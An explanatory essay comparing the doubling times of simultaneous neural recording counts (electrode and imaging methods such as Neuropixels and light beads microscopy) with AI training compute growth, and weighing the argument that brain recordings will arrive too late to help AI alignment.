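# How fast neural recording grows compared with AI training compute, and what the gap means for alignment

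## What is being counted, and the argument built on it

Neural recording means measuring the activity of individual nerve cells in a living brain. One common measure of progress is the number of cells scientists can record at the same time. *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, Stevenson Lab's running tally of published experiments, shows that this number has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. AI developers measure training compute, the total arithmetic used to produce a model, which doubles about every five months for the leading language models. Some people interested in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and act safely when instructions don't cover a situation) compare these rates and conclude that brain recordings will come too late to help.

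Konrad Kording compared neural recording with computing in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), before the gap between them became a concern for alignment. He plotted the number of neurons recorded at once against the speed of ordinary microprocessors, which doubled every two years, and found that computers had improved far faster. He wanted neuroscientists to borrow tools from molecular biology, where the cost of reading DNA was falling faster still.

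### Recording single neurons

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals of its own. Most neurons in a mammal's brain send them as spikes, which are electrical pulses about a millisecond long in which the voltage across the cell's membrane jumps by 50 to 100 millivolts and then falls back. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies mostly in when they come and how often. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the technology for reproducing brains in computers, gives typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for human neurons that are not responding to anything in particular. Mouse neurons range from less than one spike in a thousand seconds to 50 or more every second.

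Electrophysiology detects spikes with electrodes, fine conductors that an experimenter pushes into the tissue. The electrode normally ends up outside the cells, where a spike produces a signal of 50 to 100 microvolts, about a thousandth of the voltage change inside the cell, according to the course notes *Basic Neurobiology*. The signal shrinks further with distance, so an electrode picks up only nearby neurons, often several at once, mixed together in a single voltage trace.

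Spike sorting separates the trace into spikes from individual neurons. Software first finds the moments when the voltage dips sharply enough to count as a spike. It then groups these dips by their shape, which differs from neuron to neuron, and by which recording sites registered them. Grouping by site requires a probe with several sites close together. A tetrode has four, typically 25 to 50 micrometres apart according to the review *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015), so one spike leaves a large dip at the nearest site and smaller dips at the others, which shows roughly where the cell is. Each group of spikes counts as one neuron if it passes some checks. One check, described on the teaching page *Extracellular electrophysiology*, uses the brief pause after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire again. If a group contains many spikes separated by less than this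 pause, it is probably two cells that the software has merged.

So a "recorded neuron" is inferred from voltages, and the number of recording sites on a probe differs from the number of neurons it detects. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers put Neuropixels probes (silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites) into the brains of eight patients during surgery. A probe could read 384 sites at a time, and a single insertion detected up to about 100 neurons. The researchers isolated 596 neurons across all eight patients. The simultaneous recording count includes only neurons measured at the same time in one animal or person, so the relevant figure here is about 100.

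Recording neurons at the same time matters because much of what neuroscientists want to know is how neurons act on one another, which is hard to see by combining recordings from different brains or different days. Kording points out that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. Going from 100 neurons to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500.

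The other main method, calcium imaging, uses light. Experimenters usually change the animal's genes so that its neurons produce a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, so active cells brighten, and a microscope films them. Each cell has its own place in the picture, so one recording can include a great many neurons without the need to separate mixed voltages.

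Calcium imaging loses the precise timing of spikes. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, and filming more cells generally means a lower frame rate. Zanichelli and colleagues give 1 to 30 frames a second as the usual range. In the largest mouse recording they describe, researchers filmed up to a million neurons at two frames a second. At that rate, a neuron firing ten times a second would produce five spikes between frames, which the film could not show separately. In many types of neuron, a single spike leaves no visible trace.

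Voltage imaging, in which the glow follows the cell's voltage directly, might eventually capture as many neurons as a camera can and time their activity as precisely as an electrode does. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a recording of some 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames a second, though from a single larval zebrafish. Neither kind of imaging can currently record single neurons in living people, for ethical reasons and because both depend on genetic tools. The counts for humans therefore come from electrodes, as does the seven-year doubling time.

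How large any of these numbers is depends on the brain. Rounded from the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected, the totals are:

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm about 1 mm long) | about 300 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million |
| Human | about 86 billion |

Some of these neuron counts are uncertain. Estimates range from 130,000 to 140,000 neurons for the adult fly's brain and from 63 to 70 million for the adult mouse's. The worm's 300 neurons are counted across its whole body, and only about half are in its head.

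A recording's coverage is the share of a brain's neurons that it captures. A million neurons is a little over 1% of those in a mouse brain, but about 12% of those in the mouse's neocortex, the outer layer where that recording took place. The second share is larger because most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In a human brain, a million neurons is roughly one in every 86,000.

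### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little to improve the model's outputs. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

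Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so if the chips were never idle, the total would be 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). In practice chips are sometimes idle, so the actual total would be lower. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. A developer can increase training compute without faster chips by using more of them or running them for longer.

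### Doubling times

Both growth rates rest on the same formula. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year grows exponentially, and

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

gives its size after a time t, where N0 is the size at the start and T is the doubling time. Setting t to one year turns a doubling time into a yearly factor. With T = 7 years the factor is 2^(1/7), or about 1.10, which is growth of 10% a year. Going the other way, a quantity that grows by a factor g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. That makes T = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

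A 10,000-fold increase takes about 13.3 doublings. AI training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so it grows that much in a little under six years, and Epoch AI does report growth of about 10,000× since 2020. Neural recording doubles every seven years, so it would take 93 years.

The formula describes steady growth, but it can't be used to predict whether either quantity will keep its past doubling time. That depends on laboratories, budgets and physics.

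### Why recordings might matter for alignment

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean beyond the literal words, and can cooperate. These abilities come from the structure of the brain and the way it learns, so researchers who understood that structure might be able to build something similar into AI. The paper also discusses at some length how humans wage war and discriminate against outsiders, and it favours copying selected properties of the brain over copying a whole mind. Proposals range from training AI models on brain data to whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain neuron by neuron. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk,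 focuses more narrowly on the mostly inborn part of the brain that sets goals and rewards for the part that learns. Developers face a similar task when they try to give a learning machine the right goals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the proposals that involve modelling a brain can use recordings both to fit the model and to test whether it behaves like the original.

### The argument

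The case that all this will come too late has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The simultaneous recording count grows slowly, doubling about every seven years, and will go on growing at something like that pace.
2. The training compute of leading AI models grows fast, doubling about every five months.
3. This growth in compute will soon bring advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work.
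4. Findings that would help alignment need far larger recordings than any that exist.
5. Therefore, neuroscience that depends on recordings will come too late to help align advanced AI.

The parts of this argument come from different people. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a post by lisathiergart (2023) on the web forum LessWrong, summarises a two-hour meeting of sixteen researchers and specialists on what neurotechnology could do for alignment. Participants ranked groups of proposals by likely impact, feasibility and development time. They rated the groups most likely to help alignment as the least feasible and slowest to develop, and saw a risk that some would not be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the comments, one reader guessed that most of the interesting uses need very many precise connections to the brain, possibly millions.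 Sumner L. Norman agreed and gave a doubling time of 7.4 years for the number of neurons recorded at once. That exchange contains rough versions of the argument's first and fourth premises.

Epoch AI reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Concluding that AGI will arrive soon also requires a forecast. The 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* relies on a forecast of AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Its dates for emulating a human brain begin in the mid-2040s, and it finds "essentially no overlap" between the two timelines. The post applies the same argument to emulation, the most demanding of the proposals.

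People who favour brain-based safety research can accept that it has a deadline. The LessWrong post *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which shares its title with the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, urges researchers to understand the brain's safety mechanisms and try to implement them before developers build more advanced systems. On that view, researchers need the recordings some time before advanced AI is built, because they still have to analyse them and turn the findings into working methods.

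The argument depends on what "far larger" means in the fourth premise. If the recording count doubles every seven years, it grows by a factor of 2^(10/7), or about 2.7, in ten years and by about 7 in twenty. "Far larger" need not mean a whole brain for the argument to hold. If a useful finding required ten times as many neurons as anyone can record today, the wait would be about 23 years, longer than the 20-year outer limit in the 2026 post. This calculation doesn't use the growth rate of training compute, which matters only as a reason to expect advanced AI soon. Someone who expects advanced AI within ten years for other reasons would reach the same conclusion.

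## The seven-year doubling time for electrode recordings

The seven-year figure comes from Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording's paper *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). They gathered 56 studies from roughly five decades, starting with the single-electrode experiments of the 1950s, and plotted the largest numbers of neurons recorded at once against the year. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the points lay close to a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years, according to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026).

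The margin of 0.4 years reflects how precisely these 56 studies determine the slope, assuming that a straight line is the right shape and that these are the right studies to include. Most later estimates fall well outside the margin because they use a different shape, different studies, or both.

The estimated doubling time depends partly on the starting date. Stevenson Lab begins its tally around 1950, when multi-electrode recording began, but mentions a simultaneous recording from a frog's nerve in 1929. If that recording captured two neurons, growth to 1,000 neurons in 2026 would be about nine doublings in 97 years, or almost 11 years each. Growth was also slow in the decades just after 1950. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review, notes that several groups were recording pairs of neurons in the 1960s, but that systematic efforts to record many at once did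 not begin until the 1980s. A doubling time calculated over the whole period averages those slow decades with the faster ones that followed.

### The forecast of 1,000 neurons

Stevenson and Kording also projected that, if the trend held, physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within some 15 years, or by around 2026.

The prediction was about right. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports recording an average of 1,139 neurons at once, using two silicon probes at a time, over 40 sessions in six mice. Urai, Doiron and colleagues had already judged the prediction "borne out" in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021).

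If anything, the forecast was too low. Stevenson and Kording drew their line through the largest counts of each period, but 1,139 is one team's average, so some of its sessions must have had higher counts. A fair test would compare the forecast with the record for 2026, which is at least 1,139.

The growth rate since 2011 also depends on how many neurons one thinks could be recorded at the start. A trend line that reaches 1,000 neurons in 2026 and doubles every 7.4 years passes through about 250 in 2011. Growth from 250 to 1,139 in 15 years implies a doubling time of 6.9 years. But one of the developers of the Neuropixels probe, in an article reposted by StatNano (2022), recalls that the best probes of 2010 could record roughly 100 neurons at a time, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 years. Both starting points may be correct, since an experimenter who inserts several probes can record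 more neurons than any single probe detects.

### From wires to Neuropixels

Every recording site needs a path for its signal out of the brain and an amplifier to make the signal usable. When each site has its own wire, adding sites thickens the bundle, and it damages more of the tissue the experimenter wants to study. Progress has mostly meant fitting more sites and electronics into the same small space.

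The Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* (2017) reports that the most common device in 2017 was still the tetrode, which has four recording sites. Silicon probes, which university workshops made with techniques borrowed from the chip industry, typically had 64. Researchers working with monkeys could also implant grids of electrodes in the surface of the brain. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that these grids read up to 256 channels (a channel is one site being read at a given moment), but only at fixed depths near the surface.

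University workshops could not match commercial chip factories, which had little interest in making a few chips for neuroscientists. So in 2013 four non-profit organisations committed $5.5 million to have Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, manufacture the Neuropixels probe. It had nearly 1,000 recording sites along a shank 10 millimetres long, with switches that let the experimenter choose 384 of them to read at once. A chip on the probe amplified and digitised the signals and merged them into a single data stream, so the number of wires leaving the animal no longer grew with the number of sites. Imec planned to sell the probes at cost from 2018, for about 1,000 euros each.

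The next version, Neuropixels 2.0, has more than 5,000 sites spread over four shanks but still reads only 384 at a time. The Quad Base, the probe that Chang and colleagues used, has the same shanks and sites but reads 1,536 channels. The extra electronics are in the part that stays outside the brain, which is about three times as wide as before. The number of channels doubled twice between 2017 and 2026, from 384 to 1,536, an average of 4.5 years per doubling, though the whole increase came with a single product. Until then, experimenters who wanted to record more neurons at once had to insert more probes.

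In rodents, at least, the number of neurons recorded has grown in fairly steady proportion to the number of channels. Shortly before Neuropixels went on sale, Jason Chung, a graduate student in Loren Frank's laboratory in San Francisco, was recording 350 to 400 neurons at once in a rat with 16 flexible probes and 1,024 electrodes. Frank told the Simons Foundation that this was five times what his group had managed before. Implanting that many electrodes required planning for 18 hours of surgery. Chang and colleagues used three times as many channels, 3,072, and recorded about three times as many neurons. Both experiments recorded a little over one neuron for every three channels. As a rough check on the growth rate, a threefold rise in a little over nine years is a doubling time of just under six years. Two experiments from different laboratories, in different species, can't establish a trend,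 but the result is closer to the later estimates than to 7.4 years.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a $60 million programme to speed up progress by building devices that could record a million neurons at once within four years. A news report on Caltech's website quotes Kording on the pace the programme was meant to beat: "We'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain." Ten years later, the average that Chang and colleagues reached is still about a thousandth of DARPA's target. Mineault and colleagues nevertheless think that, with enough money and a concerted effort, engineers could bring the doubling time for electrodes down to two years. The DARPA programme is a reason to doubt that money alone would be enough, although $60 million is small by the chip industry's standards.

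### Why later estimates are shorter

Stevenson later revised his estimate to six years, but his laboratory's web page still gives about seven, in the wording of the 2011 paper, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* still quoted 7.4 years in 2024. People who cite the seven-year figure today are therefore usually citing a fit to data that end before anyone had used a Neuropixels probe. Urai and colleagues added a decade of newer recordings to the plot, but they extended the old trend line instead of fitting a new one.

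Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who later led the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap, estimated the doubling time in 2021 on his blog, xcorr. He used the electrode recordings in Urai and colleagues' data and got 4.5 years. Much of the difference from the 7.4-year estimate comes from how his model treats errors.

The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the count, so missing by a factor of two matters equally whether the true count is 4 or 4,000. Mineault instead used a Poisson model, in which the typical scatter around an expected count is the square root of that count. If the line predicts 4 neurons, the typical scatter is 2, or 50%. If it predicts 1,000, the scatter is about 32, or 3%. The fitted line therefore has to pass close to the large recordings but can miss the small ones by a large percentage. A study with 1,000 neurons has roughly a hundred times the influence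 of a study with 10. Since the large recordings are nearly all recent, the fit mostly measures recent growth, and Mineault points out that his line misses the early data.

A Poisson model may not suit this problem. Recordings from the same year differ by much more than 3%, because laboratories use different numbers of probes in different parts of the brain. When Mineault tried the same model on imaging data, it failed because the points were too scattered, so he switched to one that allows for extra spread. The electrode data probably need such a model too, though less urgently.

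Mineault's other fit let growth curve upward on a logarithmic scale, after the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini asked why it should follow a straight line. The amount of computing a dollar buys has curved upward in this way for more than a century, which means that its doubling time has shrunk. The curved model matched the recording data visibly better than the straight line and put the doubling time at 3.6 years as of 2021, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. That interval is too narrow to trust because it depends on the Poisson assumption about scatter. The apparent acceleration could also come from Neuropixels raising counts once, by a large step near the end of the data, in which case the curved model would show acceleration even if no similar step follows.

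By 2021, Stevenson, who had published the seven-year figure, had repeated the analysis with slightly different models and replied with estimates from 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

The most thorough re-estimate is from 2024. Mineault and colleagues collected all 44,000 neuroscience abstracts on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before journal publication, up to September of that year. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the 513 papers whose abstracts mentioned new large-scale recording methods or unusually large datasets, and then to extract the number of neurons recorded at once from the full text of each. Mineault checked the results by hand. The team merged them with the earlier collections of Stevenson and Kording and of Urai and colleagues, removed duplicates, and dropped any paper if ten earlier ones had each recorded more neurons. This left 151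 papers, covering both electrodes and imaging. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the neuron counts from electrode recordings after 1990 gave a doubling time of 5.2 years, give or take 0.2. The same method gave 1.6 years for imaging.

This fit returns to the conventional treatment of errors, so the Poisson model can't explain why its doubling time is below 7.4 years. Starting in 1990 leaves out the decades when experimenters recorded one or two neurons at a time, and the newer papers add the Neuropixels years. Mineault and colleagues made both changes at once, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

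The 5.2-year doubling time describes the leading edge of the field, because the rule for dropping papers keeps only recordings near the record for their time. The search may also favour recent large recordings, because a language model searched for them in the bioRxiv years, while people collected the older entries by hand. If large recordings from the 1990s are missing as a result, the fitted line is too steep and the true doubling time is somewhat longer.

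The last column below converts each doubling time into the wait for a tenfold increase, which takes 3.3 doublings.

| Estimate for electrodes | Data and method | Doubling time | Wait for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 56 studies since the 1950s, straight line | 7.4 years | 25 years |
| Stevenson's update | later version of the same tally | 6 years | 20 years |
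| Mineault, 2021, on xcorr | data of Urai and colleagues, Poisson model | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| Mineault, 2021, on xcorr | same data, accelerating trend | 3.6 years as of 2021 | 12 years, or less if the acceleration continues |
| Stevenson's reply, 2021 | several slightly different models | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 15 to 19 years |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | near-record papers after 1990, straight line | 5.2 years | 17 years |

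A doubling time of five to six years seems to describe recent decades better than seven. Stevenson's later range and the 2024 fit overlap in that interval, and the crude comparison between the rat and mouse experiments gives a similar figure.

The correction slightly weakens the argument that recordings will come too late. At seven years per doubling, a finding that requires recording ten times as many neurons as today is 23 years away, beyond a 20-year forecast for AGI. At 5.2 years per doubling, it is 17 years away, within that forecast. Someone who expects AGI within ten years can accept any estimate in the table and still conclude that a tenfold increase will arrive too late, unless growth speeds up further.

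Mineault and colleagues also predict that recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be commonplace by 2035. That is hard to reconcile with their own doubling time if "commonplace" means what a good laboratory normally achieves. If the count starts at the 1,139 neurons recorded by Chang and colleagues and doubles every 5.2 years, it reaches 10,000 in about 2042. Reaching 10,000 by 2035 would require a doubling time of less than three years. The prediction fits the largest experiments better, since working back from 10,000 in 2035 at the 5.2-year doubling time gives about 2,300 neurons in 2024. New hardware could still make the prediction come true. The makers of Neuropixels are developing probes for tens of thousands of neurons in rodents and monkeys, according to *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species*, a November 2026 news item from the European Animal Research Association.

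### Records, ordinary recordings and pooled totals

Every estimate in the table describes recordings at or near the record. Ordinary experiments are smaller and have grown at a different rate. The Simons Foundation's article put the usual yield in rodents in 2017 at between one neuron and a few tens, rising to 100 or 200 in the hippocampus, where yields are unusually good. By 2026, Musacchio writes, recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons had become routine, though he includes imaging in that. If a typical electrode experiment went from 30 neurons to 300 over those nine years, its doubling time would be 2.7 years, much shorter than that of the records. Laboratories were catching up with a device that they could suddenly buy, and EARA says that thousands of them now use it. Growth should slow once they have caught up.

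The number of neurons recorded also varies widely with the same equipment. Trautmann and colleagues designed a Neuropixels probe for monkeys, with a shank 45 millimetres long, 4,416 sites and the usual 384 channels. In one recording from the visual cortex, they picked up 446 neurons at once, more than one per channel. Another team used a prototype of that probe in a part of the parietal cortex that is active when monkeys make decisions. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, which reuses those data, gives 54 to 203 neurons per session.

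| Recording | Animal | Channels read at once | Neurons at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Frank, 2017 | rat | 1,024 | 350 to 400 |
| *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* | monkey | 384 | 54 to 203 |
| Trautmann and colleagues | monkey | 384 | 446 |
| Chang and colleagues | mouse | 3,072 | 1,139 on average |

Some of the variation comes from what researchers count as a neuron. Urai and colleagues call the lack of consensus on spike sorting a major challenge, and note that electrodes favour cells with large or frequent spikes, so quiet neurons close to the probe may go uncounted. The 1,139 neurons reported by Chang and colleagues are those that Kilosort, a widely used sorting program, labelled as good. For several analyses the team applied stricter criteria, such as requiring a neuron to be present for more than 80% of the session. Applying similar criteria to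 every study would lower the counts, and might change the slope if standards have shifted over the decades. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, the same count can describe quite different measurements now that laboratories use a wider range of methods, and a graph of record counts by year hides those differences.

The literature also contains much larger totals that are easy to mistake for simultaneous counts. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, published a map of activity across the mouse brain based on more than 620,000 neurons from 139 mice, or about 4,500 per mouse. Even the per-mouse figure is not a simultaneous count, because earlier brain-wide recordings relied on inserting probes one after another, as Chang and colleagues explain. An earlier study by Nick Steinmetz and colleagues, which Urai and colleagues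 describe, also pooled mice to reach about 30,000 neurons.

Researchers can also pool neurons recorded from one animal on one day. Trautmann and colleagues report a session with 3,029 neurons from a single probe, but they recorded from five stretches of the shank in separate blocks of trials, so neurons from different blocks were never measured at the same moment. Such totals are very useful for learning which parts of the brain respond to what, but much less useful for studying how neurons affect one another.

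Electrodes record far fewer neurons in people than in mice. In surgical patients, Neuropixels probes have reached about 100 neurons per insertion, which is roughly what the best probes recorded in 2010 and about a tenth of what Chang and colleagues now record in a mouse.

None of the doubling times above separates people from animals, so they don't apply directly to human recordings. Probes that can read 1,000 neurons already exist, but the limits in people are medical. According to EARA, teams in Boston and San Francisco insert modified Neuropixels probes during brain operations, into tissue that the surgery will remove or affect anyway, and a British team plans to record from awake patients. The number of neurons recorded in people could therefore jump if regulators and surgeons accept the newer probes, or stay near 100 for years while the number in mice keeps doubling.

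## Why imaging counts grow faster, and what they leave out

Recording more neurons with electrodes means putting more hardware into the brain, but a microscope stays outside. One laser and one detector can image every neuron in view, so adding neurons mostly means imaging a larger piece of tissue. In the 2024 fit by Mineault and colleagues, the largest imaging counts doubled every 1.6 ± 0.2 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about five years, compared with 17 for electrodes.

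*Improving scalability in systems neuroscience* (Chen and Pesaran, 2021) describes a trade-off in microscopes among speed, field of view and depth, so the largest counts depend partly on how slowly the experimenter is willing to film.

### How a microscope records a million neurons

Brain tissue scatters light, which blurs an ordinary microscope's picture of anything far below the surface. Two-photon microscopy uses an infrared laser whose photons each carry too little energy to make the calcium indicator glow. The indicator has to absorb two photons at almost the same instant, which happens often only at the beam's focus, where the light is most concentrated. Nearly all the glow that reaches the detector therefore comes from the focus, even if the tissue scattered it on the way out. The microscope sweeps the focus across the tissue to build a picture point by point.

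Scanning one point at a time is slow. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) introduced light beads microscopy, which scans 30 depths almost at once. Their laser fires a pulse into a loop of mirrors roughly every 200 nanoseconds. On each trip round the loop, one mirror lets a little of the light out towards the brain and sends the rest round again. A trip takes 6.7 nanoseconds, and each portion of light focuses about 16 micrometres above the one before. After 30 trips, a single pulse has lit a column of 30 points, or beads, about half a millimetre tall. The indicator glows for only 6 or 7 nanoseconds, so the glow from one bead has mostly faded when the next portion arrives. When light reaches the detector, its arrival time shows which depth it came from.

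The deepest bead needs the most power, because tissue scatters away more of its light on the way down. The loop supplies this automatically, since the deepest bead leaves first and the circulating pulse weakens on every trip. For an equal signal at all depths, the share of the light that leaves on each trip should be

T = 1 − e^(−d/l)

where d is the spacing between beads and l is the distance over which scattering cuts the focused light to about 37%. With d = 16 micrometres and l = 200, T is about 8%, and the deepest bead starts out with about ten times the power of the shallowest.

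Demas and colleagues also cut out measurements they didn't need. Two-photon microscopes often fire several pulses at each point and space the points closely. The team took detailed films, deleted pixels, and checked how well their software still found the neurons that people had marked by hand. Accuracy suffered only when the points were more than 5 micrometres apart, so they used that spacing, with one pulse per point.

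The finished microscope takes 141 million measurements a second, which the experimenter can use to film a larger block of tissue or to film it more often. In one recording, the team filmed 207,030 neurons in a block of mouse cortex measuring 3 × 5 × 0.5 millimetres, 4.7 times a second. In another, they filmed about a million neurons in a block of 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 millimetres, about twice a second. Both recordings covered a little over 30 cubic millimetres per second, so the larger block had to be filmed at a slower rate. It had only about twice the volume but almost five times as many neurons, so the software must have found more than twice as many cells per cubic millimetre. Such counts therefore probably also depend on how the mice were bred and how the analysis was set up.

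Earlier attempts to split a laser in this way had reached only 12,000 neurons, according to The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain*. One invention raised that number about 80-fold, whereas the makers of Neuropixels took nine years to raise the number of channels on a probe fourfold.

### Testing the 1.6-year doubling time

In 2021, Urai and colleagues added imaging to the plot of electrode recordings. Imaging had recently overtaken electrodes and was growing faster. They drew no trend line for it, and they warned that higher counts can also mean lower signal quality. Mineault and colleagues later estimated the growth rate, but their fit counts a neuron filmed twice a second the same as one filmed 30 times a second.

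The million-neuron recording dates from 2021. Four years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still wrote that researchers could monitor about a million neurons in a mouse. With a doubling time of 1.6 years, the count would have reached 5.7 million by then, or 4.7 million at 1.8 years, the slow end of the margin. By December 2026 the trend would reach about ten million, more than the roughly eight million neurons in a mouse's entire neocortex.

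Imaging counts jump when someone builds a new kind of microscope. If a recording has six times as many neurons as the trend predicts, the trend takes about four years to reach that count, so four years without growth don't prove that the trend has ended.

Physical limits, however, give reason to expect slower growth from light beads microscopy. The review *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* describes the method as limited only by how much light the tissue tolerates and by the nature of fluorescence. If beads must arrive 6.7 nanoseconds apart so that the fluorescence from each can fade before the next, a single detector can separate at most about 149 million beads a second, and the microscope already takes 141 million measurements a second. Recording many more neurons would require several detectors working in parallel, an indicator that fades sooner, or a lower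 frame rate.

Average growth is slower when measured over a longer period. Zanichelli and colleagues say that calcium imaging in mice has grown from a few thousand neurons to about a million since 2008. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, that is 8.4 doublings in 17 years, or one about every two years. Two years seems a safer doubling time for extrapolation than the fitted trend's 1.6. Zanichelli and colleagues also name 100 million neurons as a key challenge for the coming decade. Reaching it would take a doubling every 1.5 years, which is slightly faster than the fitted trend and considerably faster than the average since 2008.

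### Counting samples as well as neurons

Researchers learn much less from a neuron filmed twice a second than from one whose every spike they can time. Zanichelli and colleagues account for this by calculating an information rate. They multiply the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of times a second that the method usefully samples each one. They cap the sampling rate at 200 times a second because electrodes read the voltage tens of thousands of times a second, mostly to capture the shape of each spike, and without a cap those readings would outweigh everything else.

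Take a million neurons imaged at 2 frames a second and 2,000 neurons recorded with electrodes:

Imaging: 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 samples a second

Electrodes: 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 samples a second

Imaging records 500 times as many neurons as electrodes but has only five times the information rate. At 5 frames a second, it would have 12.5 times the rate. The result depends heavily on the cap, which Zanichelli and colleagues chose as a compromise between fast electrodes and slow calcium signals. Electrodes can time spikes to about a millisecond, and with a cap of 1,000, the 2,000 neurons recorded by electrodes would have the same information rate as the million recorded by imaging.

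By this measure, neural recording has improved about a hundredfold in the 17 years since 2008. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, slower than the growth in imaging counts and faster than the growth in electrode counts. The hundredfold figure is rounded, and any gain from 50-fold to 200-fold would put the doubling time between 2.2 and 3 years.

The choice of measure also changes how close researchers seem to be to recording a whole brain. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion samples a second. The million-neuron film captures more than 1% of the neurons but only 0.014% of the samples.

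The formula counts chances to observe something, so calling the result "information" overstates it. A neuron that fires once a second doesn't provide 200 separate facts in that second, and neighbouring neurons often do much the same thing. The count is useful for comparing methods but is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned.

### Filming voltage instead of calcium

The calcium signal itself is slow, and a faster microscope can't change that. Voltage indicators, which sit in the cell's membrane, avoid that problem, but their signal is faint. The indicator used in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes in brightness by about 10%, compared with more than 50% for many calcium signals. The signal also lasts only about a millisecond, so the experimenter has to take hundreds or thousands of frames a second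 and collects little light in each. Turning up the laser heats the tissue and bleaches the indicator.

Makin (2026) writes in *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* that until recently these recordings typically covered around ten neurons. But *High-speed low-light in vivo two-photon voltage imaging of large neuronal populations* (2023) reports following more than 100 neurons in awake mice for an hour.

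In July 2026 Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University, which also built the light beads microscope, published FlatMux, a version that records voltage. It splits the laser into 28 beams, which the experimenter can aim at one layer of the cortex or divide between two. The most neurons recorded at once is 180, according to Makin. The microscope can also film half a millimetre deep, or at 2,000 frames a second. When the team stimulated a mouse's whiskers, neurons in layer 4 responded before those in layers 2 and 3, a sequence far too quick to capture at two frames a second. Adam Cohen, a Harvard chemist who was not involved, told Makin that the system's cost and complexity could keep other laboratories from using it.

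FlatMux takes 150 million samples a second, according to Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring*. The light beads microscope takes almost as many, at 141 million. At these similar sampling speeds, the same laboratory can record calcium in a million neurons or voltage in fewer than 200.

Larval zebrafish are easier to film because they are translucent and their brains are only about 0.2 millimetres thick. Wang and colleagues used a light-sheet microscope, which shines a thin sheet of laser light through the brain from the side while a camera photographs the whole lit slice at once. The team refocused on each slice by moving a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram, because moving a lens would take too long. They photographed the full set of 30 slices 200.8 times a second.

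The microscope could resolve single cells in about 85% of the brain, but the team got usable recordings from only 12,935 to 19,039 neurons per fish, at most about a quarter of an estimated 78,000. Some neurons never produced a visible indicator. The team also discarded 8% to 41% of the cells because blood cells passing through the light cast moving stripes that could look like spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 25,000 to 33,000 neurons for zebrafish voltage imaging, probably from an earlier version of this work, which the journal received in December 2023.

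Even 200 frames a second was too slow for this indicator. When Wang and colleagues filmed a single slice at 1,000 frames a second and kept only every fifth frame, 30% of the spikes disappeared. In simulations with an indicator whose glow lasts a few milliseconds, 99.7% of spikes remained after the same reduction. That indicator was too dim for the main experiment, so the team hopes for a future one that is both bright and slow. According to Trafton (2026), in *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*, the team is also working on a version for mice, whose brains scatter far more light.

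The information rates of these recordings rank very differently from their neuron counts.

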